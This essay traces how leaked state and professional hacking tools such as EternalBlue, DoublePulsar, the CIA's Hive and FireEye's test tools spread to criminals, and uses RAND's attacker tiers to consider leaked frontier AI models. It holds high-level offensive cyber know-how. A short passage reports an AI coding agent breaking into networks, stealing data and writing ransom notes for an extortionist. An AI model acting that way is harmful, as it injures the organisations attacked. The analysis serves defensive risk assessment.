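# How state and professional hacking tools reached ordinary criminals, and what that predicts for leaked AI models

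## Attacker tiers and the ways a hacking tool passes between them

An offensive cyber capability is the mix of tools, software flaws and skills that people use to break into computer systems to spy, steal or do damage. The best capabilities have mostly belonged to a few state agencies and specialist companies, but they do not always stay there. DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021) point out in *Countering cyber proliferation* that the Russian, North Korean and Chinese governments all reused EternalBlue, an attack tool that the United States allegedly built. Criminals have also obtained tools of this class, along with others from security firms and more skilled criminals. The process by which a rare capability becomes something many people can copy, buy or rent is called commoditization. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) links it to a growing range of actors who use cyberattacks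 for political effect or money.

When a capable tool reached ordinary criminals, did it make the best criminal groups more dangerous, or did it only bring the mediocre ones closer to their level? Would a leaked frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) have the same effect, given that it can write new tools?

### The steps of an intrusion

Most intrusions begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. Somebody finds the flaw and writes an exploit, code that uses it to make the program do what the attacker wants. One flaw is often not enough, so attackers link several exploits into an exploit chain. An exploit kit is a package that picks and delivers the right chain for each target device.

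A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Once a fix exists but some users have not installed it, the flaw is an n-day. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, defines zero-days more narrowly, as flaws the maker does not know about, and puts known but unpatched flaws in a middle category.

N-days stay useful for a surprisingly long time. Makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to produce a patch, according to Smeets, and plants then take more time to install it. When the Russian state group Sandworm cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, it used a known flaw in Siemens relays to get past the protection at a substation. Smeets also quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who told a conference that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network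 without zero-days. A leaked zero-day usually becomes an n-day, because the leak alerts the software's maker, but it can still do plenty of harm.

A successful exploit gets the attacker's code running on one machine. That code is usually an implant, a program that remains on the machine to control it or take data from it, and that receives commands from command-and-control servers. The attacker then gains further privileges and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). A post-exploitation framework is software for managing this stage. Finally, the attacker copies the files they want, or encrypts files and leaves a ransom note.

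The SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, shows how patiently attackers can carry out the later steps. Sella Nevo of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes it in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). The attackers hid a backdoor in the software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations downloaded. They chose more than 200 of these organisations for further malware and directed each of those intrusions by hand. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its servers, and the attackers had access for roughly 14 months before anyone caught them.

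### RAND's five levels

Few attackers could do that. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers mainly by who they are and what they want: states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. These categories don't help much in judging how far a tool has passed down to less capable attackers, because criminals range from teenagers with downloaded scripts to sizeable organisations, some staffed by moonlighting state hackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) instead grades operations by the people, time and money behind them, in five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Here, an attacker tier means a class of attackers at roughly one of these levels.

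| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
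| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

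The levels describe single operations, so one organisation can appear at several of them. A capable criminal group that launches low-priority attacks on thousands of targets is working at OC2, and the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, then tenfold again to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. Among criminals, the largest increase is between a lone professional (OC2) and a syndicate (OC3).

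RAND concedes that a single scale combines factors that vary separately, such as funding, skill and prior access, and it calls the levels thresholds along a continuum. The evidence is stronger for the lower levels. Nevo says that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year, while experts disagree widely about what the top states can do. Money is an unreliable measure. Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that vary by six orders of magnitude, as much as RAND's lowest and highest budgets differ.

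RAND wrote the scale for AI developers, who need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. No system is secure against everybody, and each further level of protection costs more, so a developer has to decide whom to keep out. RAND therefore defined five security levels, each meant to stop operations at the matching capacity level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to protecting research know-how. It finds that the two lowest levels require little beyond good industry practice, while the top two would restrict how researchers travel and communicate and might need government help. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for the fifth security level, and *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses OC1 to OC5 as its list of attackers when it estimates the harm from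 AI-assisted hacking.

Plans of this kind assume that lower-tier attackers remain less capable than higher-tier ones. Tier compression is the narrowing of that gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an early case involving AI. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent scanned for ways in, broke into the networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote the ransom notes. A defender would not expect this from RAND's description of an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

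GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey about worms, which are malware that spreads by itself from machine to machine. Combined with a risk model in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the survey gave a plausible estimate of billions of dollars a year in extra damage from data-destroying worms. The median respondent put the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 about three times higher if that ability became widely available. Because these are forecasts from a pilot survey, the predicted increase in risk deserves more trust than the exact figures.

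### Why a tool is only part of a capability

A leaked exploit covers the first step or two of an intrusion. *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021), published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, divides an offensive capability into five "pillars". The first is vulnerability research and exploit development, and the second is malware development, including implants. The third is technical command and control, which includes servers, domain names and hosting companies that ignore complaints. The fourth is operational management, which means choosing targets and running the team, and the fifth is training and support. A code leak provides the products of the first two pillars and perhaps some of the third, but not the people to manage operations or train others.

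Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, has a similar list: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He puts people first, including linguists, analysts and administrators as well as hackers. He thinks outsiders also overlook infrastructure. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on it to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, which is over nine times RAND's whole budget for an OC2 operation. Testing takes further work. Smeets cites the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that knowing what a tool will encounter on the target's network, and how to handle it, is harder than finding the flaw.

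Smeets is writing about military commands, though, and a criminal can do without much of what they need. An extortion gang needs no advice on the law of war, and it seldom needs one particular victim, since any firm that has not patched the flaw and can pay will do. A tool alone should therefore be worth more to a gang than to a new cyber command with an assigned target, even if the gang must still negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds.

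A group's size may limit what it can do, whatever tools it has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats organisation as a constraint separate from technical skill. On its scale, groups of 12 to 30 people have defined roles, but it takes 30 to 100 people and a formal hierarchy to sustain campaigns, recover from failure and begin long-term research. Groups of more than 100 can keep their knowledge when individuals leave. This rests partly on a 2008 study by Asal and Rethemeyer, which linked the size and connections of terrorist organisations to how many people they killed. Whether hacking groups scale the same way is an open question, and a small group with good automation might not.

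According to RAND, states develop attack tools once and reuse them many times, so each operation after the first costs far less. Anyone who picks up a leaked exploit gets that lower cost without having paid for the research.

### Routes downward

How much of the rest comes with a tool depends on how it travels. In a public leak, someone posts the tool where anyone can take it. Attackers and the maker of the vulnerable software get it at the same time, and the attackers then race the people installing the fix. The new owners have no instructions beyond whatever leaked, and nobody to ask for help.

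In theft and resale, an insider, a thief or a broker passes the tool to a buyer, who may sell it on. Fewer people get the tool this way, but the maker of the targeted software may not learn of the flaw for months, so it can remain a zero-day.

Some tools start as lawful products that companies sell to professional testers, who break into networks with the owners' permission. Criminals use a cracked licence, a copy with the restriction to paying customers removed. This gives them a finished product with documentation, but the vendor is still in business and can change the product or go to court.

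Source code, the human-readable text of a program, can become public because its author released it on purpose or lost control of it. A buyer or thief who has the source code can alter the tool so that antivirus software no longer recognises it, add features, or learn how it works. How a tool works is much harder to learn from a compiled program.

Renting a tool requires the least of the customer. The owner keeps and normally maintains the tool, and lets others use it for a fee or a share of the proceeds. In the criminal form, ransomware as a service, developers supply the extortion software to attackers called affiliates, who give them a cut. DeSombre and colleagues call the legal or half-legal form access as a service, in which companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments access to phones and data, often with training included. By 2020, analysts had attributed 72 of the zero-days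 that Google's Project Zero team had recorded in real attacks since 2014. DeSombre and colleagues count 14 of these as the work of private firms, more than any single state. But renters depend on the owner, who can raise the price, get arrested or disappear.

Skill can also move without a tool, when people change employers. The UAE firm DarkMatter grew out of a project that recruited former US intelligence staff, and recruits like these bring management and training with them. Export controls barely restrict such moves. When DeSombre and colleagues wrote, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on export controls for hacking tools, covered only items from the command-and-control pillar.

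### Floor and ceiling

The floor of a tier is what an ordinary member can do, and its ceiling is what its best members can do. Imagine a country with twenty extortion gangs. Nineteen get in with stolen passwords and hit about two small firms a month each. The twentieth employs two good researchers who find their own flaws, and about once a year it gets into a bank. Then somebody leaks an exploit for a mail server that half the country's firms run. The nineteen gangs each go from two victims a month to ten. The exploit saves the twentieth gang's researchers some work, but the gang could already get into those firms, and the bank is no easier to break into. The tier's floor has risen without any change in its ceiling, which is enough for tier compression. A year later nearly every firm has installed the fix, and the nineteen are each back to two victims a month.

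The nineteen gangs had borrowed capability, meaning they could use a tool that someone else made. The twentieth has generative capability, because its researchers can make a replacement when an exploit stops working. A gang can move from the first kind to the second. A member who studies leaked source code closely enough may learn to write the next exploit, and DeSombre and colleagues warn that buyers who receive training can develop tools beyond the ones they bought. A leak can also let criminals attack targets that even the twentieth gang could not reach before, such as fully updated phones.

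RAND's experts roughly scored how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with a given method, from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Amateurs (OC1) scored 3 for exploiting flaws that already have a patch and 1 for finding and exploiting a new zero-day, while the top states (OC5) scored 5 for both. Amateurs thus trail the top states by two points where they can reuse what others have found, and by four where they must find it themselves. Crime syndicates (OC3) scored 4 for zero-days. On that estimate, the best criminal groups could already make their own exploits and had less to gain from anyone else's. The scores all concern the theft of model weights from an average technology company, and they date from 2024, before AI models became good at finding flaws.

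## EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers invited bids for a collection of stolen American hacking tools. The group attributed the tools to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for an unusually skilled team of spies. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), like most researchers, takes that team to be the NSA's hacking unit. The auction failed (Fortune, *A Group Linked to Leaking NSA Spying Tools Is Making Another Threat*, 2017), and over the next eight months the group published the tools piece by piece. The best-known release, on 14 April 2017, contained an exploit named EternalBlue. Within eleven weeks attackers had built it into two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, that stopped work at hospitals, ports and factories.

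Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Schneier writes in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* that they were probably affiliated with the Russian government. The group kept asking for money, and in the week of WannaCry it offered to send paying customers more exploits every month.

The Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017), which kept a running log of the leak, found that the April release contained operational notes, documentation on how to stay hidden in a network, and a framework called FuzzBunch from which an operator could run 13 exploits. In terms of the Atlantic Council's five pillars, the leak therefore included some training material as well as exploits and implants. The files seemed to date from 2013 or earlier, though, and none of the exploits worked as delivered against Windows 10. Attackers adopted a few of the Windows exploits and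 left much of the remaining archive unused.

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue with update MS17-010 on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak. Baram, in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons*, mentions the common belief that the NSA warned Microsoft once the agency knew it had lost the tools. EternalBlue was thus an n-day when it became public, and the attacks that followed used it against people who had not installed the free update or whose version of Windows was too old to receive it.

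### What EternalBlue and DoublePulsar did

Windows computers share files and printers through a system called Server Message Block (SMB). The oldest version of Microsoft's SMB software mishandled certain malformed requests, which let an attacker overwrite part of the receiving computer's memory and run code of their choice with high privileges. Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), a database entry for the flaw, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and states that exploiting it requires no user interaction.

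DoublePulsar was the implant that EternalBlue normally delivered. It ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and stayed in memory, where antivirus software had trouble detecting it. It did little except let the attacker load any other program onto the machine, such as a spying tool or ransomware. A criminal who already had ransomware therefore needed to write little additional code.

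A worm can spread faster with an exploit that needs no user action. Malware that travels by email has to wait until somebody opens an attachment, and most recipients never do. A computer infected through EternalBlue could immediately look for others with the same flaw and infect them, and each of those could do the same. If every infected computer infected just one more each hour, a single infection would grow to more than 200,000 in under 18 hours. There were many potential victims because Windows often had SMB switched on by default. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) compares the scale of the SMB attacks to that of Conficker, a worm from 2008.

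### The timetable of 2017

| Date | Event | Days after the patch | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes MS17-010 | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 16 April | mnemonic sees leaked exploits spreading ransomware | 33 | 2 |
| 25 April | Reported DoublePulsar infections pass 200,000 | 42 | 11 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
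| 18 May | Researchers find EternalRocks, a worm built from several leaked tools | 65 | 34 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

Defenders had a patch 31 days before the leak, which is rare, and 59 days before WannaCry. That was too little time for many organisations. NotPetya was still able to exploit the flaw 105 days after the patch, six weeks after WannaCry had made it widely known.

The 28 days from the leak to WannaCry and the 74 days to NotPetya are poor measures of how long an attacker needs to adopt a leaked exploit. Some attackers were using the leaked tools over the Easter weekend. NotPetya's developers also had to prepare a way to reach their victims through a Ukrainian software company. The Slovak security firm ESET later found that the company's updates had carried a backdoor since 14 April, by coincidence the day of the leak.

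### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware attached to a worm. It spread within local networks and across the internet, and EternalBlue was the only way in that mnemonic could confirm. Once on a machine, it installed DoublePulsar and used it to load the part that encrypted files. According to Check Point Research, many victims already had DoublePulsar on their machines from earlier attacks.

Symantec reported in May 2017 that a nearly identical version of WannaCry had been circulating since February, which helps show how much EternalBlue contributed. The earlier version spread between machines with stolen passwords and hit only a handful of organisations. The May version came from the same people and differed mainly in using the leaked exploit to spread, which is the obvious reason it caused a worldwide outbreak.

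The WannaCry outbreak could have been considerably worse. Before locking a machine or spreading further, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web domain, and it shut down if the domain responded. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher registered that domain, which turned it into a kill switch. After that, copies that reached a new machine shut down before locking it or spreading, as long as the machine could contact the domain.

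Estimates of the number of infected computers range from more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries (National Audit Office, *Investigation*, 2017) to 300,000 in 150 countries (Baram). The financial cost is much less certain. Within days of the attack, Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, put the potential cost at $4 billion, and people have repeated that figure ever since. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the cost in the "billions", while Itkin and Cohen write of hundreds of millions. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, and Cyence's figure can't settle the matter because it came from a model while the outbreak was still under way.

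The best evidence about harm comes from English hospitals, because the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK parliament, investigated them in detail. At least 80 of 236 hospital and other health trusts suffered disruption. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of these. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had disrupted their own services by shutting down email and other systems as a precaution, because they had received no central guidance in time. Staff went back to pen and paper. The worm also infected 595 general practices, and hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

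Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that about 19,500 were cancelled in total, assuming the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Nobody recorded how many family-doctor appointments were cancelled. The health department could not give the auditors a figure for the cost, but in October 2018 it published an estimate of about £92 million. As far as the authorities know, no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

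The audit also describes an ordinary ransomware attack in October 2016, before any of the leaked Windows tools were public, that led to 2,800 cancelled appointments at a single trust in northern Lincolnshire. WannaCry led to about seven times as many cancellations across the whole of England. EternalBlue added breadth, allowing WannaCry to do to dozens of trusts in one day what a common criminal had already done to one.

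The audit also explains how a two-month-old flaw could still cause this damage. The NHS's digital agency had sent critical alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the update, but it could not force them to. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the update was available, though people often blame Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Better management of the firewalls facing the internet would have protected even the unpatched machines.

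### NotPetya

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its crude payment scheme suggests that the ransom was a disguise. Victims had paid only about $10,000 by 4 July 2017, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*. Paying did not allow them to recover their files. The attack's purpose was destruction, mainly in Ukraine.

The attackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes, and put their malware into its updates, so customers installed NotPetya when they updated the program. Inside each network, NotPetya spread to unpatched machines using EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools to log in to other computers, including fully patched ones.

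No public estimate divides the damage between these routes, but the way NotPetya spread limits how much of it the leak can explain. Nearly all the first infections came from the poisoned update. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not search the whole internet for victims, only the networks it could reach from an infected machine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET's estimate that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, as one would expect of malware delivered through Ukrainian tax software. Inside a network, EternalBlue helped NotPetya spread to unpatched machines, and stolen passwords let it reach patched ones. Without the leak, it would probably have spread more slowly and missed some machines, but it would still have been a disaster.

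The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-known victim. It lost about $300 million and had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018) and Axios. The journalist Andy Greenberg traced the infection to a single computer in Odessa on which the company had installed M.E.Doc. Other victims included the food company Mondelez and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl.

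The usual estimate of the total, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. The government has not published the calculation. An earlier count, in the Washington Free Beacon's *White House*, put companies' costs at $1.2 billion. The gap may partly reflect losses that firms had not yet reported, but it also shows that the larger figure is too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

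### Two famous cases of spread between states

Governments blame other states for both WannaCry and NotPetya, although people often cite the attacks as proof of what happens when state weapons reach criminals. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea in late 2017, and American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the following year. In February 2018 both governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted six officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, who they said belonged to the unit behind Sandworm. Russia denies any part in NotPetya.

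Both attackers were already capable before the leak. Sandworm had caused two blackouts in Ukraine, and North Korean hackers had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. By RAND's scale, both could already mount long operations with large teams, and the leak saved them from having to find a flaw themselves. Baram expects such reuse to become normal and cites a third state-linked case, an Iran-based group that Symantec found using EternalBlue by early 2018.

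State and criminal hacking are hard to separate in North Korea's case, since its hackers steal to raise money for the government, and WannaCry did demand a ransom. Even so, the two most damaging episodes are evidence that tools pass from one government to another. They provide little evidence about ordinary gangs, which has to come from less famous malware.

### What criminals did with the leak

The first claim of criminal use came within days of the leak. The developer of AES-NI, a small ransomware family that had appeared in February 2017, released an "NSA Exploit Edition" and told reporters that he was breaking into servers with EternalBlue and another leaked tool, EsteemAudit. In CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers latest leak a gold mine for both criminals and researchers*, he says he contributed only the payload and praises the NSA's specialists for the rest. A Symantec director told CyberScoop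 that these two tools were among the easier ones in the archive to learn to use.

He may have been boasting, since his only proof was a screenshot of a scan. According to Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild*, researchers thought he was more likely getting in through poorly secured remote-desktop connections, as other ransomware crews did. Infections did rise a little in the week after the leak. On 16 April mnemonic separately logged leaked exploits being used to distribute ransomware, but it did not name the family, so this doesn't confirm his story. An AES-NI ransom was then about $1,900.

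DoublePulsar infections are better documented, although the counts disagree. Internet scans found about 15,000 infected machines on 20 April, and five days later mnemonic reported more than 200,000. Trend Micro reported over 40,000 at around the same time. Check Point Research put the total before WannaCry at more than 400,000, in some 150 countries. The researchers used different scanners, and each could detect only machines that were open to the internet. Even the lowest count means that thousands of computers were compromised within a week of the leak. Check Point Research could not tell whether one attacker or many were responsible.

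The security firm Proofpoint discovered Adylkuzz, a program that used EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to install cryptocurrency mining software on other people's machines. It had been active since 2 May at the latest, ten days before WannaCry, and possibly since 24 April. Hardly anyone noticed, because mining software only slows a computer down. After infecting a machine, Adylkuzz also closed the SMB connection to keep out competitors, which Proofpoint thought might have protected some machines from WannaCry.

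Cryptocurrency mining became the most natural criminal use of the exploit. Miners need a large number of machines, no matter whose, and have no ransom to negotiate. EternalBlue could supply those machines. In January 2018 Proofpoint described Smominru, a network of more than 526,000 infected Windows machines that had spread partly through EternalBlue. Its operators had mined cryptocurrency worth up to $3.6 million, a good income for a small gang but only about $7 a machine.

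Established banking-fraud groups also adopted EternalBlue, mostly to spread within a network after breaking in. Retefe, a program that steals from customers of Swiss, Austrian and other banks, added the exploit in September 2017. Victims still had to open an attachment before the exploit could spread the infection to neighbouring computers. TrickBot, a larger banking-fraud operation, began experimenting with ways to spread inside networks in July 2017 and later used both EternalBlue and EternalRomance. It went on to provide access for ransomware gangs, so in this case the leak did contribute to serious organised crime, although the leaked exploits were one component among many in software that TrickBot's developers constantly rewrote. Other attackers used EternalBlue to deliver older remote-control programs, two of which OffSeq's *OSINT* names as Nitol and Gh0st.

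The EternalRocks worm combined four of the leaked exploits, two scanning tools and DoublePulsar, which was more of the NSA's toolkit than WannaCry had used. It took control of machines in preparation for future attacks and carried no ransomware. Its author needed some competence to assemble it, but did not have to discover any of the flaws.

The most disputed case is Baltimore. In May 2019 ransomware called RobbinHood shut down much of the city government's computer system, which the city estimated would cost it about $18 million. *The New York Times*, citing people who knew the investigation, reported that EternalBlue had been a key component. The NSA told a Maryland congressman that it had seen no evidence of this, and outside researchers who examined a sample of RobbinHood found no EternalBlue code and no ability to spread by itself. The intruders could have used the exploit separately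 at an earlier stage, but Baltimore should not count as an example of criminal use until someone publishes evidence that they did. If they did use it, the city was still vulnerable to a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 26 months earlier.

### Reuse before the leak

At least two groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* described a long-established espionage group that had used a variant of DoublePulsar on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. The group used it against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. CBS News explains that Symantec's policy is not to name countries, but others link Buckeye to China.

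Buckeye delivered the implant with its own exploit tool, which combined the Windows flaw behind EternalRomance with a Windows zero-day that does not appear in the Shadow Brokers' tools. Microsoft did not fix the zero-day until March 2019. Symantec's preferred explanation is that Buckeye recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Consistent with this, Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the kit. Its DoublePulsar also supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked copy did, so it probably came from a more recent operation.

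The second group, APT31, also has links to China. Its exploit, which Itkin and Cohen call Jian, gave an intruder who was already on a Windows machine full administrator rights. They noticed that Jian collected a long description of the Windows version it was running on but used little of it. Other Chinese exploits they had studied didn't do this, and it looked like a leftover from somebody else's larger system. They searched for other files with the same internal table and found them in the Shadow Brokers' archive, in an NSA exploit from 2013 called EpMe. APT31 had built its copy by October 2014. The American defence company Lockheed Martin detected and reported it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017.

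In this case the group had the NSA's actual files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Check Point's *Jian* suggests three ways the group might have obtained them: from an NSA operation against a Chinese target, from an NSA operation on a third party's network that the group was also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own attack servers. The first two require no failure of secrecy at NSA headquarters, because anyone who uses a hacking tool has to send it to someone else's computer.

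These earlier cases differ from the 2017 outbreaks in nearly every respect. The tools remained zero-days for a year while Buckeye had them and for more than two years while APT31 did. The known targets were few, and the motive was probably espionage. Both groups could take apart and rebuild another team's exploit, and Buckeye improved its copy within six months, so they could already develop exploits themselves. The most skilled users had used the tools before the least skilled got them in April 2017. A defender relying on the news would have concluded that the danger began that month.

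Buckeye's exploit tool also stayed in use after the group seemed to disappear in mid-2017. American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. Somebody was using the tool with different malware in September 2018, and Symantec found a version dated March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the second flaw. The group may have continued in secret or passed the tool to a partner.

### How long it lasted

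Attackers kept using EternalBlue well after the news coverage stopped. Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit* reports that a year after the leak, attempts to use it against ESET's customers rose above the highest peaks of 2017. (The headline is misleading, since Microsoft's update had also fixed Windows 10.) Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that in the first half of 2019, the company's products detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware families combined. In February 2022, nearly five years after the patch, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

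The most recent figures, for the second quarter of 2026, are in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. WannaCry hit 7.14 per cent of the 71,860 users attacked by ransomware that quarter, or about 5,100 people. Nine years after its release, it was the most common named ransomware family. The next named family was at 2.31 per cent.

These are attacks that the software blocked, so they show how much WannaCry is still in circulation, not how many people it harms. They also don't show that criminals still choose it, because a worm spreads without an operator. The security firm Sophos found in 2019 that the copies still in circulation were mostly altered versions that ignore the kill switch and have a damaged ransomware component. A forgotten infected machine can therefore keep attacking others for years without locking its owner out, so the owner has little reason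 to clean it. The gangs that do serious damage have moved on to newer flaws. Qilin, which listed more victims on its extortion site that quarter than any other group, was involved in attacks on business VPN software that began in May 2026, when the flaw they exploited was still a zero-day.

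## State tools that leaked and did not spread

EternalBlue was the main evidence when Baram predicted that the reuse of stolen state tools would become normal. Leaks that lead to nothing get a few days of news coverage and are then forgotten, so anyone who reasons from the famous cases will overestimate how often leaked tools spread.

Kaspersky's *Attacks with Exploits* reports that the company's database listed 5,005 vulnerabilities in common software in April 2017, and that attackers seldom used most of them. Six exploits or groups of exploits accounted for just over half of the users who encountered any exploit in 2016. But of the roughly 80 flaws that Kaspersky had seen spies and other targeted attackers use since 2010, about two thirds were used by more than one group. So although a random flaw will probably never matter to anybody, there is a good chance that a flaw one capable group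 has used will be used by another. Capable groups had already used most of the state tools that leaked, so the fact that some of them did not spread needs explaining.

### What criminals left in the Shadow Brokers archive

The Shadow Brokers released their first tools in August 2016 as free downloads to advertise their auction. They included EXTRABACON, which exploited a zero-day in Cisco network hardware, and JETPLOW, an implant for Cisco devices (Tripwire, 2017). In theory, these tools were more dangerous than EternalBlue because Cisco had no patch ready and its firewalls protected many company networks.

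EXTRABACON worked only for someone who could reach a firewall's management service and knew its password. An attacker who meets both conditions is usually inside the network already. Control of a firewall is also more useful to a spy who wants to read the traffic than to an extortionist who wants the files behind it. Others may have reused some of the leaked material. While studying another of the leaked exploits, Cisco found a related flaw in products it still supported, and in September 2016 it confirmed that someone had used that flaw against some of its customers. Cisco did not say who, and it could have been the NSA.

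In April 2017 the group published the password to the file it had failed to auction. The file contained a disorganised set of Unix exploits, mostly for old software. A week later the group released the Windows tools, including DanderSpritz, a post-exploitation framework that let an NSA operator manage a long intrusion. According to Tripwire, DoublePulsar probably loads a fuller implant called PeddleCheap, which then connects to DanderSpritz.

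WannaCry's developers and the cryptocurrency miners used the leaked tools up to DoublePulsar, then loaded their own programs instead of the framework. All the tools had leaked on the same day, with the same publicity, but these attackers took the ones that got them onto other people's machines. They had little use for a framework designed for patient work inside one network.

### The CIA's tools and a late descendant

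WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a very large collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, in March 2017. A New York jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak in 2022. The documents were mainly manuals and internal notes, and WikiLeaks held back the working exploits, so most readers learned what the CIA could do but couldn't do it themselves.

A skilled reader can sometimes work out an exploit from leaked notes alone. Cisco studied the documents and found a flaw in 318 of its switch models, and an independent researcher rebuilt a working exploit before Cisco released a patch.

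In November 2017 WikiLeaks started another series, Vault 8, by publishing source code that anyone could download and alter. Security Affairs' *Vault 8* identifies the release as Hive, the platform the CIA used to control its malware. Hive let operators send commands to implants on compromised devices and disguise the traffic, but they needed another tool to break in.

The first known derivative was caught almost five years after the leak. On 21 October 2022 a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers leave open to attack, captured a backdoor delivered through an n-day in F5 network equipment. 360 Netlab's *Heads up! Xdr33, A Variant Of CIA’s HIVE Attack Kit Emerges* traces it to the leaked Hive code. Its makers had added commands and rearranged some data formats. They had also used templates from the leaked code to forge security certificates in Kaspersky's name, which made the traffic look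 less suspicious. The internal version number had risen from 29 to 34, so the backdoor may have gone through several rounds of development.

360 Netlab doubted that the CIA was behind xdr33, because the changes were unsophisticated and the exploit was an n-day, and blamed an unnamed attack group instead. The lab's Chinese report, *警惕:魔改后的CIA攻击套件Hive进入黑灰产领域* by Alex.Turing and Wang, goes further and claims in its title that the modified Hive kit has entered the criminal underground, though its evidence is a single sample.

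### FireEye's test tools and OilRig's backdoors

In December 2020 the American security firm FireEye (2020) announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen the tools its staff used to test clients' defences. The tools ranged from simple scripts to frameworks. Many were already public, and others were public tools that FireEye had altered to avoid basic detection. None contained a zero-day. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* lists 16 flaws that the stolen exploits targeted, all of them well known.

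FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures with the announcement, according to its chief executive, quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked*. Most were rules that common security products could use to recognise the tools. FireEye also listed the flaws that its clients and everyone else should patch. CISA had no reports of malicious use when it published *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), and no well-documented case has emerged since.

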